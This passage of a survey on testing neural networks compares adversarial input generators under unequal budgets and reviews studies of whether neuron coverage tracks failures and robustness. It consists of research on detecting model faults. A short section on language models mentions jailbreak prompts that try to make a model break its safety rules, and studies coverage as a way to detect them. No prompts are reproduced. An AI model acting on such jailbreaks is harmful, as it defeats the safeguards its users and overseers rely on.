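Some of the changed labels are not adversarial examples in the usual sense, because Hong and colleagues included images that the network already misclassified and counted any change from its original prediction. A few of these changes may have corrected a mistake. They also ran PyCT on four other classifiers, where it changed more labels than a differential evolution attack did. The two largest were convolutional networks with 11 and 15 million parameters, far bigger than the LSTM that the earlier version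 could not handle, but PyCT again treated only one colour value as symbolic.

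## Direct comparisons between strategies

Researchers usually test a new generator against others that use the same strategy, so few experiments compare different strategies on the same network. Such experiments are hard to interpret unless every generator had the same running time, number of queries, perturbation budget and success criterion.

On the toy network, the last two conditions change which tool wins. FGSM's input changes the label without raising neuron coverage, and DeepConcolic's raises coverage without changing the label, so the winner depends on which of these is scored. It also depends on the budget. With an L-infinity limit of 0.03, FGSM succeeds and a tool that can change only one coordinate fails. With an L0 limit of one coordinate, PyCT succeeds, but FGSM's step is not allowed because it changes more than one.

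### DeepConcolic and DeepXplore

Sun and colleagues compared DeepConcolic with the white-box DeepXplore on their MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, starting each tool from a randomly chosen image. DeepXplore needs several networks, so they made their own network its target and added two that come with the tool. The table gives the neuron coverage that each tool reached:

| Tool and setting | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
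|---|---|---|
| DeepConcolic, L-infinity | 97.60% | 84.98% |
| DeepConcolic, L0 | 95.91% | 98.63% |
| DeepXplore, lighting | 80.77% | 77.56% |
| DeepXplore, one rectangle | 82.68% | 81.48% |
| DeepXplore, small dark patches | 81.61% | 83.25% |

DeepConcolic achieved higher coverage than DeepXplore in every comparison, though on CIFAR-10 its L-infinity version led DeepXplore's best setting by less than two percentage points. DeepConcolic was allowed up to 12 hours, whereas DeepXplore finished in seconds. Sun and colleagues do not report how many queries each tool made or how many inputs it produced, even though extra inputs can only raise coverage. The tools also limited changes to the inputs in different ways, with DeepConcolic minimising the distance from the original input and DeepXplore restricting the kind of change.

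DeepXplore would probably have covered more than 80% of neurons with more time and more starting images. Pei and colleagues reached 100% neuron coverage on their own networks and reported how long it took.

The success rule also favoured DeepConcolic, which pursued neuron coverage at every step, while DeepXplore looked for disagreements between networks as well. Sun and colleagues did not count the adversarial examples that DeepXplore found on these networks, so the experiment does not show which tool finds more failures.

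### PyCT and differential evolution

Hong and colleagues matched more of the conditions when they compared PyCT with a black-box differential evolution attack. Each tool had 900 seconds per image and could change one input coordinate, meaning one colour value of one pixel. Success meant that the network's top label differed from its original prediction. They used the first 100 CIFAR-10 test images on five classifiers, which makes 500 pairs of model and input:

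| Network | Parameters | Evolution: labels changed | PyCT: labels changed | Only PyCT succeeded | Only evolution succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 1 layer | 395,609 | 4 | 46 | 45 | 3 |
| Transformer, 2 layers | 396,769 | 8 | 54 | 47 | 1 |
| Transformer, 8 blocks | 108,262 | 9 | 40 | 35 | 4 |
| ResNet18 | 11,183,562 | 21 | 85 | 65 | 1 |
| VGG16 | 14,995,146 | 33 | 75 | 44 | 2 |
| All five | | 75 | 300 | 236 | 11 |

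PyCT changed the label in 60% of the image-network pairs and differential evolution in 15%. Both succeeded on 64 pairs, PyCT alone on 236, and differential evolution alone on 11. Hong and colleagues calculate that a split as uneven as 236 to 11 would arise by chance with a probability of about 4 × 10⁻⁵⁶. Their calculation assumes that the pairs are independent. They are not, because every network was tested on the same 100 images, but the gap is too wide for this to change the conclusion that PyCT succeeds more often.

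The number of queries was unequal, which matters more. The success rate of differential evolution levelled off before the 900 seconds ended. Hong and colleagues think the search had either used up its query allowance or got stuck, and they do not treat the remaining images as robust.

The average times also suggest that evolution succeeded early or not at all. On the two-layer Transformer, it averaged 829.6 seconds per image. If each of its 92 failures counts as 900 seconds, its eight successes took about 20 seconds each. The same calculation gives about 80 seconds for the one-layer Transformer and less than 10 for the other three networks. Restarting evolution from new random candidates might therefore have made better use of the remaining time.

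PyCT's average of 272.0 seconds on the two-layer Transformer is not a comparable measure of speed, because some failed runs must have stopped before the time limit and lowered the average. The 46 failures alone would have taken 41,400 seconds if each had run to the limit, but all 100 runs together took only 27,200. The times also exclude the SHAP calculation, as in the branch-ordering experiment.

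PyCT also had some help from tuning. Hong and colleagues set the balance between influence and path length at 0.6, a value that had done well in the experiment on the two-layer Transformer with the same 100 images. They also chose a separate limit on the size of the symbolic formulas for each family of models. As in that experiment, the 100 images included some that the networks already misclassified.

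The experiment included no gradient attack, although anyone who can run PyCT has the weights that such an attack needs. A simple version would use the gradient to find the coordinates that most affect the label, then try extreme values for each. It might even be practical to try every one-coordinate change. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, each with 255 alternatives, so there are about 783,000 such changes. Testing them all in 900 seconds would require classifying about 870 images a second, a modest rate for a small classifier on a graphics card. This would establish whether any one-coordinate change alters the label, whereas a failed search by PyCT or evolution does not rule one out.

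### Three strategies on tabular data

No published experiment seems to have run white-box, black-box and concolic generators of adversarial images on the same networks with the same budget. The nearest equivalent is *Automatic Fairness Testing of Neural Classifiers through Adversarial Sampling* (2021), in which Zhang, Wang and colleagues studied discrimination rather than adversarial examples. They looked for people whose predicted label would change if only a protected attribute, such as age, race or gender, were different.

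The paper's tool, ADF, follows gradients. AEQUITAS makes random changes and learns which attributes are most worth changing. SG, short for symbolic generation, builds a decision tree that approximates the network near an input. It then negates conditions in the tree and solves for new inputs, much as a concolic tester does with a program.

All three ran on six-layer networks trained on census, bank and credit records. In the global phase, each tool generated 1,000 samples (600 for the credit data) in a wide search for discriminatory inputs. In the local phase, the tools started from the same discriminatory inputs and generated 1,000 samples around each. The table gives the number of discriminatory inputs found:

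| Data and attribute | AEQUITAS, global | SG, global | ADF, global | AEQUITAS, local | SG, local | ADF, local |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census, age | 101 | 291 | 658 | 216 | 422 | 598 |
| Census, race | 95 | 139 | 456 | 153 | 371 | 526 |
| Census, gender | 37 | 54 | 334 | 189 | 210 | 321 |
| Bank, age | 43 | 142 | 872 | 221 | 634 | 708 |
| Credit, age | 175 | 247 | 594 | 448 | 600 | 750 |
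| Credit, gender | 47 | 87 | 451 | 142 | 280 | 337 |

The gradient tool, ADF, ranked first in all twelve comparisons, followed by the symbolic tool and then the random one. Although the comparisons used equal numbers of samples, the tools did not necessarily do equal work, because ADF could take up to ten gradient steps per sample in the global phase.

In a second experiment, ADF and SG each ran for 500 seconds. ADF found 6.5 times as many discriminatory inputs as SG on average, with ratios from about 2.5 to 15. The share of generated samples that were discriminatory was almost the same, at 42.8% for ADF and 41.5% for SG, so ADF, the gradient-based tool, did better almost entirely because it generated samples faster. This experiment did not include AEQUITAS.

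SG solves constraints taken from the tree, so it needs only the network's outputs, whereas DeepConcolic and PyCT need its weights. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the tree approximates a deep network poorly, which would limit SG but not the other two. They also had to reimplement SG from its published description because its code was not available. Their records have at most 20 attributes, whereas images have thousands of pixels, so the ranking may not carry over to images.

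*Constrained Adaptive Attack* (2024) describes gradient attacks on tabular data as more efficient but less successful than search-based attacks, and combines the two to find as many adversarial examples as possible. In Lin and colleagues' image experiments, by contrast, the gradient attack was far faster than the black-box search and about as successful.

### Equal mutations and equal time

*Testing Neural Networks via Bayesian-Guided Exploration of Decision Landscapes* (Duan, Che and Yang, 2026) compared only white-box tools, but it controlled the budget more tightly than most studies. Every tool was given the same 100 seeds for each data set and 10,000 mutations per seed, and a test succeeded if it changed the network's original prediction.

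BayesWarp combines white-box and black-box testing. It uses gradients to find the regions of an image that matter most to the prediction, then searches within those regions using the network's confidence scores. After each attempt, it updates a statistical model and uses it to choose the next change, favouring changes that look promising or whose effect is still uncertain. The competing tools, ADAPT, NSGen and SUNTest, use neuron activations as a guide.

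On ResNet-50, the best version of BayesWarp found about 6,236 failures and took 1.77 seconds per failure, while ADAPT found about 2,843 and took 2.21 seconds per failure. These figures imply that BayesWarp ran for about 76% longer in total. BayesWarp found a failure for every seed, and ADAPT for 83% of them. If each had run for the same time at its own rate, BayesWarp would have found about 25% more failures than ADAPT instead of 119% more. Its lead over NSGen, which took 1.87 seconds per failure, would have shrunk from 42% to about 6%.

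The tools also had no common limit on how much they could change an image. Duan and colleagues instead measured afterwards how close the images were to the originals, and BayesWarp's were the closest. They ran ADAPT only on MNIST and ImageNet, SUNTest only on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and NSGen only on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, because parts of these tools depend on the networks they were designed for.

### Four generators on three image sets

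In *Towards Assessing Deep Learning Test Input Generators*, Mzoughi, Haj Yahmed and colleagues (2025) compared four generators that they had not developed themselves: DeepHunter, SINVAD, DeepFault and AdvGAN. DeepHunter is a fuzzer, and SINVAD searches an autoencoder's latent space. DeepFault looks for neurons that are active mostly when the network is wrong, then changes images to activate them. AdvGAN trains a second network to produce the change to an image in a single pass.

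The study classes DeepHunter and DeepFault as white-box and the other tools as black-box, but it also describes SINVAD as maximising neuron coverage, which would require reading activations. It included no concolic tools. The networks were LeNet-5 for MNIST, VGG16 for CIFAR-10 and EfficientNetB3 for ImageNet, each with 1,000 correctly classified images.

In the table, LPIPS uses another network's features to measure how different two images look, and a lower score means a more natural result. The size of the change is an average L2 distance, with its standard deviation in brackets.

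| Tool | Data | Seeds with a failure | LPIPS | Size of change | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepHunter | MNIST | 71.4% | 0.45 | 2.50 (0.64) | 2.15 |
| DeepHunter | CIFAR-10 | 72.0% | 0.23 | 4.47 (1.81) | 46.34 |
| DeepHunter | ImageNet | 34.0% | 0.22 | 12.26 (4.56) | 1,080 |
| DeepFault | MNIST | 1.0% | 0.17 | 0.13 (0.02) | 0.18 |
| DeepFault | CIFAR-10 | 90.0% | 0.61 | 7.85 (0.51) | 0.97 |
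| DeepFault | ImageNet | 42.6% | 0.44 | 5.79 (0.30) | 743 |
| AdvGAN | MNIST | 99.1% | 0.12 | 3.83 (0.52) | 15.60 |
| AdvGAN | CIFAR-10 | 83.8% | 0.29 | 5.34 (0.72) | 25.20 |
| AdvGAN | ImageNet | 32.0% | 0.30 | 1.28 (0.10) | 60 |
| SINVAD | MNIST | 89.0% | 0.29 | 9.41 (1.45) | 57.60 |
| SINVAD | CIFAR-10 | 52.3% | 0.56 | 28.75 (4.93) | 87 |
| SINVAD | ImageNet | 100.0% | 0.94 | infinite (0) | 540 |

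On the simpler data sets, AdvGAN came first on MNIST and DeepFault on CIFAR-10. DeepFault also came first on ImageNet if we exclude SINVAD's 100%, since SINVAD's images were invalid and some were just black. Neither white-box nor black-box tools were consistently better.

All tools ran with their default settings and without a shared limit on time, queries or how much they could change an input, so the size of the changes may explain part of the ranking. DeepFault's changes were about 60 times as large on CIFAR-10 as on MNIST, where it almost always failed. AdvGAN made its smallest changes on ImageNet and had its lowest success rate there. DeepHunter does not fit the pattern of larger changes succeeding more often, but its shifts and rotations inflate any pixel-by-pixel distance.

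The share of seeds with a failure also does not show how many attempts a tool needed. DeepHunter found failures for 72.0% of the CIFAR-10 seeds, but only 5.97% of the images it generated from them were failures, and only 2.27% on ImageNet. For DeepFault and AdvGAN, the two rates were the same on every data set.

Mzoughi and colleagues measure diversity by the spread in the size of the changes. SINVAD scored highest on this measure for MNIST and CIFAR-10, and DeepHunter scored highest for ImageNet. This measure is weaker than a count of distinct wrong labels, since changes of many sizes can all lead to the same mistake.

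The times also need careful interpretation, because the researchers averaged them over only ten images and SINVAD's include training its autoencoder. With thousands of images, the training time per image would be much lower. AdvGAN's 15.6 seconds per MNIST image probably includes training as well, because one pass through a small network takes a fraction of a second. On ImageNet, the researchers also had to modify DeepHunter, DeepFault and AdvGAN to work with larger images, and could not adapt SINVAD successfully, so the results there partly reflect how well an old tool can be adapted to a newer network.

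Access to a network's internals gave no advantage in a related task, choosing which existing images to test. *DeepGD* (2023) presents a black-box selection method whose fault detection rate averaged 15 percentage points higher than the best white-box method's, with the same number of test images. The white-box methods relied on coverage and surprise, not on gradient attacks, so this result does not contradict the finding that gradients generate new inputs quickly.

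### A comparison without a common score

In *Testing Deep Learning Models*, Ahuja, Gotlieb and Spieker (2022) set out to compare five software testing techniques: differential, metamorphic, mutation, combinatorial and adversarial perturbation testing. They ran experiments on only two, both with MNIST.

Metamorphic testing checks a known relation between outputs, for example that a digit should keep its label when rotated slightly. Rotating the test images with a setting of 30 degrees lowered one network's accuracy from 99.26% to 96.23%, and a setting of 90 degrees lowered it to 57.04%. Mutation testing changes the network rather than the images, to see whether a set of tests can detect the damage. Accuracy was 96.97% after shuffling weights at a mutation ratio of 0.01, and 14.64% at a ratio of 0.5.

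These numbers do not show which of the two techniques is better, because a fall in accuracy exposes a weakness of the network in the first experiment but is evidence that the tests are sensitive in the second. The experiments also had no common budget. Ahuja and colleagues compare all five techniques only by the problems each addresses. For example, they say that differential and metamorphic testing help to decide, without a human label, whether an answer is wrong. They conclude that the techniques complement each other and recommend combining them, such as by pairing metamorphic with adversarial testing.

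### Access, cost and guarantees

According to Duan, white-box tools need deep access to the model, while black-box tools need a large number of queries. This description fits searches over pixels better than tools such as LATTE, which needs one query per generated image. Guo and colleagues describe the gradient search that concolic tools use instead of linear programming on large networks. The search starts from an adversarial change, such as one produced by FGSM, and refines it with gradient steps and binary search until a pair of inputs meets the coverage condition.

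The table below compares representative tools from each strategy. The figures for computing effort come from different computers, tasks and budgets, so they show only rough scale and can't be used to rank the tools. A guarantee here is a property that the method ensures its results have. In practice, none of these tools can prove that a network has no failures within a budget.

| Tool | Access needed | Cost in reported runs | Size of change | Largest kind of network shown | Guarantee |
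|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM (white-box) | Gradients | 0.1 s per MNIST image, under 6 s per ImageNet image | Within a chosen L-infinity limit | VGG-16, ImageNet | None |
| DeepXplore (white-box) | Gradients of several networks | About 1 s per failing input | Restricted in kind, not by a distance | VGG-19 and ResNet-50, ImageNet | None |
| ADAPT (white-box) | Gradients and activations | About 2 s per failure on ImageNet | Average L2 distance up to 0.05 in its designers' tests | VGG-19 and ResNet-50, ImageNet | None |
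| DeepHunter (grey-box) | Activations | 2 s per MNIST image, 1,080 s per ImageNet image | Few pixels by any amount, or many by a little, after at most one shift or rotation | EfficientNetB3, ImageNet | None |
| DeepSearch (black-box) | Output scores | 229 to 561 queries per success on ordinary networks | L-infinity up to 8 on the 0–255 scale | Inception v3, ImageNet | None |
| Feature-guided game (black-box) | Labels | 1 minute per MNIST image | 14.1 coordinates on average on MNIST, each to an extreme value | Traffic-light classifier with 37,632 inputs | Nearest failure on a grid, if the search runs long enough |
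| SINVAD (black-box) | Outputs and a trained image model | 58 to 87 s per image, including training | Average L2 distance of 9.41 on MNIST and 28.75 on CIFAR-10 | VGG16, CIFAR-10 (invalid images on ImageNet) | None |
| DeepConcolic (concolic) | Weights and activations | Up to 12 hours per run | L-infinity up to 0.3 or L0 up to 100 pixels, with failures found at 1/255 and 1 pixel | Convolutional network with about 155,000 parameters | With linear programming, the nearest input that has the target activation pattern |
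| PyCT (concolic) | Weights, with the network rewritten in Python | 272 to 500 s per image on average, without SHAP | One colour value, by any amount | VGG16 with 15.0 million parameters, CIFAR-10 | A rerun on the original network confirms every label change |

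## Studies of whether coverage tracks failures and robustness

DeepConcolic, DeepHunter and ADAPT search for inputs that raise a coverage score, then count the failures they find. Searching for coverage makes sense only if it is a good stand-in for what testers want. Its supporters assume that tests with higher coverage expose more failures and that retraining on them makes a network more robust. Since 2019, researchers have tested both assumptions, with mostly negative results.

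The toy network shows how the first assumption can fail. The adversarial example (0.57, 0.33) exposes a failure without adding coverage. Adding the input (0.9, 0.2) to the seed raises neuron coverage from 50% to 100%, but if A is correct it exposes no failure, because the network still outputs A, with scores of 0.70 for A and 0.45 for B.

### What a correlation can show

Researchers usually test whether coverage tracks failures on real networks by measuring both for many test suites and calculating a correlation coefficient. The coefficient runs from −1, when one quantity always falls as the other rises, to 1, when they always rise together. A coefficient near zero is good evidence that testers can't use coverage to predict failures in suites of that kind. A high coefficient is weaker evidence in favour of coverage, because something else may have raised both quantities.

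Differences in test-suite size can make coverage correlate with failures even when coverage gives no information about them. Suppose every test in a pool has a 5% chance of exposing a failure, whichever neurons it activates. A random suite of 1,000 tests will expose about 50 failures, and a random suite of 100 will expose about five. The larger suite will almost always have higher coverage too, so coverage and failures will be highly correlated across suites of different sizes. Comparing suites of equal size removes this effect.

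The choice of attack can mislead in a similar way. Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, attacked three CIFAR-10 networks with PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack. Both attacks succeeded on more than 98% of the images, so the two sets of adversarial examples contained almost the same number of failures. On ResNet50, however, the Carlini–Wagner examples raised boundary coverage by 3.9 percentage points and the PGD examples by 13.8. The gap must come from how each attack changes an image. A study that mixes attacks of different strengths and styles can therefore find a correlation that is caused by the differences between the attacks.

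### Coverage and failures

Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, kept the size fixed. They generated 2,095 suites of 100 images each for eight networks, six of which classified MNIST or CIFAR-10 images and two of which steered a car. They used PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack, and added a term to each that rewards neuron coverage. Their version of the Carlini–Wagner attack minimises

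a · L + ‖δ‖∞ + λ · Σ over layers of KL(out(x + δ), U)

Here L is the attack's loss, which is low when the network gives a wrong answer, δ is the change to the image, and a and λ are weights. KL measures how far the outputs of a layer's neurons are from a uniform distribution, U. KL is lowest when the layer's neurons are all equally active, so a larger λ activates neurons that would otherwise stay off. With a threshold of 0.2, the added term raised neuron coverage by an average of 17% of its original value.

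It also lowered the attacks' average success rate from 65% with λ = 0 to 53% with λ = 1 and 35% with λ = 100,000. The toy network showed the same conflict under DLFuzz, where a large weight on h2 moved the search away from the nearest failure.

Harel-Canada and colleagues examined the correlation between neuron coverage and attack success across eight networks, two attacks and four coverage thresholds, which gave 64 combinations. Only two correlations were strongly positive (at least 0.7), while 21 were positive but weaker, 33 were negative, and eight could not be calculated. The researchers concluded that raising coverage is likely to harm the search for failures. The results better support the view that coverage is an unreliable guide to failures than that raising it does harm, because most of the correlations were weak and the average over the networks was between −0.08 and 0.10 for seven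 of the eight combinations of attack and threshold.

The correlation is unreliable because it varies with the threshold, the attack and the network, and a tester can't know in advance whether it will be positive or negative. For a ten-layer MNIST classifier under the Carlini–Wagner attack, it was −0.67 with a threshold of 0 and 0.76 with a threshold of 0.2. For the same network under PGD, it was −0.16 with a threshold of 0.2. On ResNet56, both attacks gave moderate positive correlations at that threshold.

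The suites also differed in the perturbation budget for PGD and in a confidence setting for Carlini–Wagner, both of which can affect success rate and coverage. The experiment is therefore strong evidence about adding a coverage term to a gradient attack, but weaker evidence about fuzzers, which use coverage only to decide which images to keep. Harel-Canada and colleagues report a lack of correlation, not a causal effect, and do not call neuron coverage useless.

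They also measured how natural the images in a test suite looked, using two standard scores from research on image generators. Neuron coverage had a strong positive correlation with naturalness in one of 64 results and a negative correlation in 44. They then measured how evenly the network's answers were spread over the possible labels. Three of 64 results showed a strong positive correlation with coverage and 21 showed a negative one. Some labels activate more neurons than others, so a search for coverage pushes images towards those labels. In the toy network, h2 contributes only to score B, so any search for inputs that switch on h2 will favour label B.

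*Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) repeats the study by Yan and colleagues and extends it to a larger network and a set of satellite images. The gradient attacks FGSM and PGD caused significantly more misclassifications than the coverage-guided fuzzer DeepHunter (p < 0.001), as in the original study. The paper also compares a version of DeepHunter that could only change pixel values with one that could only use transformations such as rotation and blurring, and finds no significant difference between them (p = 0.45). DeepHunter is guided by coverage and also doesn't use gradients, so comparing it with FGSM and PGD doesn't show how much of the gap is due to coverage.

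### Coverage and robustness

Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019) tested the second assumption in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*. They trained 25 networks from four families of architecture, 14 on MNIST and 11 on CIFAR-10. They attacked each network with FGSM, JSMA and Carlini–Wagner, then retrained it separately for each attack on the original data plus that attack's adversarial examples. This gave them 100 networks, including the originals. The project took more than 6,100 GPU hours, of which 4,150 were spent calculating eight coverage criteria and 17 other measures.

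They measured robustness in two ways that don't depend on a particular attack. One is an upper limit on the network's Lipschitz constant, which they calculated by multiplying the limits for each layer. In the toy network, each layer can at most double the largest change in its inputs, so the product is 4. That is twice the highest ratio of output change to input change near the seed, so the limit can overstate the network's sensitivity around a particular input. The other measure, the CLEVER score, estimates a distance within which no adversarial example exists. For the toy seed, the true L-infinity distance to the label change is 0.025.

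Before retraining, neuron coverage correlated weakly and negatively with CLEVER scores (between −0.16 and −0.29) and had no significant correlation with the Lipschitz limit. On CIFAR-10, multisection coverage, top-k coverage and likelihood-based surprise also correlated negatively with CLEVER scores. Strong neuron activation coverage on CIFAR-10 had the only positive correlation with robustness, and it was weak.

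Dong and colleagues measured coverage with the same test images for every network trained on a data set, so any difference in coverage came from the networks. The correlations show that a network is not more robust just because ordinary images activate more of its neurons. They are only weak evidence for or against the assumption of coverage-guided testers that, for a given network, a test suite with higher coverage is better.

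For each retrained network, Dong and colleagues calculated how much the adversarial examples had added to the test set's coverage and how much the robustness measures had changed. They found no significant correlation, except a negative one between top-k coverage and CLEVER scores on CIFAR-10. The number of adversarial examples varied because the attacks' success rates ranged from 25% to 94%. If larger sets had raised both coverage and robustness, the two would have been positively correlated, so differences in size can't easily explain the lack of a positive correlation.

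On CIFAR-10, how much of its original accuracy a network kept through retraining did correlate moderately with its gain in robustness, as measured by CLEVER score. The pattern didn't hold on MNIST, and GoogLeNet networks often gave results opposite to those of the other families. Dong and colleagues suggest that retraining differs from fixing a bug because it can change the whole network, with no guarantee that the new one is better.

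Yang and colleagues tested more directly whether failures that raise coverage are more useful for training than failures that don't. They split the training data into parts, applied DeepHunter's transformations to one part, and kept only the images that the current network got wrong and that raised its coverage. They added these to the training data, retrained the network, and repeated the process with the next part. For comparison, they did the same with images that the network got wrong but that did not raise coverage. If raising coverage made a failure more useful, the first set should have produced better networks.

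It did not do so on any of 11 measures, which included the misclassification rate under attack and the size of the change an attack needs (p-values from 0.079 to 0.487). This can't prove that the two sets are equally good, and with p-values as low as 0.079, a larger experiment might find a small difference. But if coverage had a large effect on retraining, this experiment should have detected it.

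Both studies found that adversarial training with gradient attacks does not protect a network against DeepHunter's images, and the replication by Yang and colleagues found that it lowered accuracy on them (p = 0.024). Yan and colleagues had attributed the lack of protection to DeepHunter's rotations and blurring, which gradient attacks don't use. Yang and colleagues disagreed, because the version of DeepHunter that could only change pixel values found failures that were just as hard to repair.

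### A criterion for whole layers

Yuan and colleagues accept much of this criticism but blame the older criteria for it. Most of these treat each neuron as a separate unit and reduce its output to a few states, such as on and off. In a real network, the neurons in a layer rise and fall together, and it is their joint pattern that represents an image. Yuan and colleagues therefore proposed neural coverage (NLC), which measures how widely the outputs of a whole layer vary across the tests:

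NLC = Σ over layers of (1 / m²) · Σ over i, j of |cov(nᵢ, nⱼ)|

Here m is the number of neurons in the layer, and cov(nᵢ, nⱼ) is the covariance of two neurons' outputs, which is large when the outputs vary a lot and vary together. When i = j, it is the neuron's variance. NLC needs no threshold, and it can detect an unusual combination of outputs even if each output is within its normal range.

To test whether criteria respond to variety or only to quantity, Yuan and colleagues took 100 test images and made thousands of copies with random noise. They argued that a good criterion should give a higher score to the 10,000 real test images than to any number of noisy copies. The table shows how much each set added to the coverage of the training data on ResNet50 for CIFAR-10, in percentage points for all criteria except NLC:

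| Criterion | 10,000 real images | 10,000 noisy copies | 100,000 noisy copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, t = 0.75 | 2.15 | 2.52 | 4.54 |
| Multisection coverage, k = 100 | 8.52 | 26.96 | 28.37 |
| Boundary coverage | 0 | 1.75 | 4.85 |
| NLC | 1.03 | 0.05 | 0.47 |

Only NLC ranked the real images first. Using ten times as many copies of the same 100 images almost doubled the increase in neuron coverage, which is the effect of size described above.

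They then compared the test images with adversarial examples made from the training images. On ResNet50, neuron coverage rose less with the adversarial examples than with the test images, but NLC rose more, by 2.4 with Carlini–Wagner examples and 22.9 with PGD examples, compared with 1.0 with the test images. The size of the adversarial sets, almost five times that of the test set, does not explain the result, because NLC still rose by 8.6 with PGD examples made from the test images.

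However, NLC appears to respond to more than errors. It rose almost ten times as much with the PGD set as with the Carlini–Wagner set, although the two contained nearly equal numbers of failures. Yuan and colleagues used a control to show that boundary coverage also responds to more than errors. They made adversarial changes to 1,000 test images without altering the network's answers. On ResNet50, the Carlini–Wagner changes raised boundary coverage by 3.3 percentage points, although the full test set had not raised it at all. NLC rose by only 0.13, which they took as evidence that it tracks failures. But the control set was a tenth the size of the full test set, which may partly explain NLC's small rise.

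Their fuzzing experiment is more convincing. The fuzzer started from 1,000 images and kept a changed image only if it raised coverage. With NLC, it found more failures than with any other criterion, and more than a random fuzzer did. The random fuzzer kept every changed image and had no limit on the size of its changes, so it too could build up changes over many rounds. NLC's advantage must therefore come from which images the fuzzer kept. Strong activation, boundary and multisection coverage were much less effective at guiding the fuzzer.

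### Whether coverage should track failures at all

*Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) disputes both the formula and the way Yuan and colleagues tested it. Jinhan Kim and Shin Yoo, who co-wrote the paper, had helped design surprise adequacy, a rival measure that did poorly in the noisy-copy test.

They first object that adding tests can lower NLC. If two tests give a neuron outputs of 10 and −10, its variance is 100. Adding tests with outputs of 5 and −5 reduces the variance to 62.5, even though the larger suite includes every test in the smaller one. Yuan and colleagues had avoided this by ignoring any test that would lower the score, but then the result depends on the order of the tests. The score stays at 100 if 10 and −10 come first, but ends at 62.5 if 5 and −5 come first, because all four tests then count. In 20 random orderings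 of real test sets, the lowest NLC was between 0.8% and 10.4% below the highest, depending on the network and data.

NLC also has no maximum, so a tester can't tell when to stop. It adds up all the layers, but the last layer contributed more than 89% of the total on every network that Kim, Humbatova and colleagues examined. These are serious faults in a measure of how complete a test suite is, but they matter less in a fuzzer, which uses the measure only to decide whether to keep one more image. The reviewers accept that NLC may be useful for that purpose, and call the fuzzing experiment properly designed.

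Their main argument, which applies to the whole field, is that coverage and the power to reveal faults are different properties. Coverage describes how much of a network's behaviour the tests have exercised. For an ordinary program, one test that triggers a crash usually covers far less code than a thorough suite in which every test passes. Similarly, a set of only adversarial examples may find many failures and still leave most normal behaviour untested. So there is no reason to expect it to have higher coverage than an ordinary test set, and a criterion that gives it a lower score hasn't necessarily failed. The same objection applies to the experiments with which Ma and colleagues introduced boundary and multisection coverage, because these also judged criteria by their response to adversarial examples.

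In the toy network, for example, the hidden layer's NLC is about 0.0002 for the seed and the adversarial example together, and about 0.016 for the seed and the harmless input (0.9, 0.2). The harmless pair scores about 70 times as high because it covers a wider range of behaviour, which is what NLC measures.

Kim, Humbatova and colleagues also tried to show that adversarial changes can make a test more useful even when they don't alter the answer, because they bring the image closer to a decision boundary. They created 101 faulty versions of a CIFAR-10 network, with defects like those developers introduce by mistake. The ordinary test set detected 44 of them, and a set with adversarial changes detected 46. The difference is too small to show that the altered images are better tests, but it casts doubt on the assumption that they are clearly worse. The reviewers recommend judging criteria by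 how well they respond to a range of real or artificial faults, or by how many failures they help a generator find.

If they are right, some of the negative results above count less against coverage as a measure of completeness, but they count just as strongly against its use in the tools described earlier, which were designed to use coverage to find wrong answers.

### Language models

*Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models* (2024) is more favourable to coverage. It compared ordinary queries with jailbreak prompts, which try to make a model break its safety rules, and found significant differences in neuron coverage. It proposes using these differences to detect jailbreaks as they happen and to decide which test prompts to run first. Any dependable difference is useful for detection, but jailbreak prompts often have unusual wording, so a difference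 in coverage doesn't show that coverage tracks the model's failures.

In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) separated these two effects. They tested seven criteria on Transformer language models with up to 7 billion parameters. For text classification, they started with 5,000 texts that the model classified correctly and made two altered sets of the same size. In the adversarial set, small changes to letters or words changed the model's answer, as when "medicine" became "medicwne" in one question. In the noise set, similar changes did not change the answer. Ma and colleagues' experiments on image networks had no such control.

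Without the control, coverage looks sensitive to errors. On Llama-2, adding one set of adversarial texts raised boundary coverage from 45.0% to 67.5%. The next table shows why this is misleading. It gives the average increase in percentage points, first for noise and then for adversarial texts:

| Criterion | Decoder-only models | Encoder-only models | Encoder–decoder models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, t = 0.75 | 1.9, 4.1 | 2.4, 2.6 | 2.8, 3.0 |
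| Multisection coverage, k = 100 | 3.8, 4.2 | 2.8, 2.9 | 4.2, 4.4 |
| Boundary coverage | 21.6, 22.1 | 19.3, 19.8 | 20.8, 19.9 |
| Causality-aware coverage | 0.1, 0.6 | 0.7, 1.0 | 0.5, 0.6 |

(Causality-aware coverage is the share of connections between neurons for which the tests reveal a causal effect.)

Almost all of the increase came from adding altered texts, whether or not the model got them wrong. Ren and colleagues estimated that errors added only about 0.3 percentage points on average. Many of the differences were statistically significant, so coverage contains a little information about errors, but far too little to be of practical use. Even that estimate may be too high, because the attacks keep altering a text until the model's answer changes, and so may alter it more than the noise does. NLC did no better, and in its original form it fell when the researchers added adversarial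 texts, as Kim, Humbatova and colleagues' objection would predict.

The criteria were better at measuring variety. In 26 of 33 settings, coverage was higher for texts that were more spread out, and in 30 of 33 it was higher when the categories were more evenly balanced. Using coverage of individual neurons to guide test generation increased the number of adversarial texts by less than 5%. Ren and colleagues doubt that this gain justifies the effort of tracking so many neurons.

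## Studies of whether generated inputs are valid tests

Ren and colleagues changed "medicine" to "medicwne", which any reader could still recognize as the same word. Most test generators rely on people giving every altered input the same label as its seed. If people would not give an input that label, the failure that the oracle records is false.

Suppose people label an input to the toy network A whenever x1 − x2 is above 0.20, while the network's threshold is 0.25. At (0.57, 0.33) the difference is 0.24, so people label the input A, the network outputs B, and the failure is real. At (0.54, 0.36) the difference is 0.18, so people and the network agree on B, but the oracle still records a failure.

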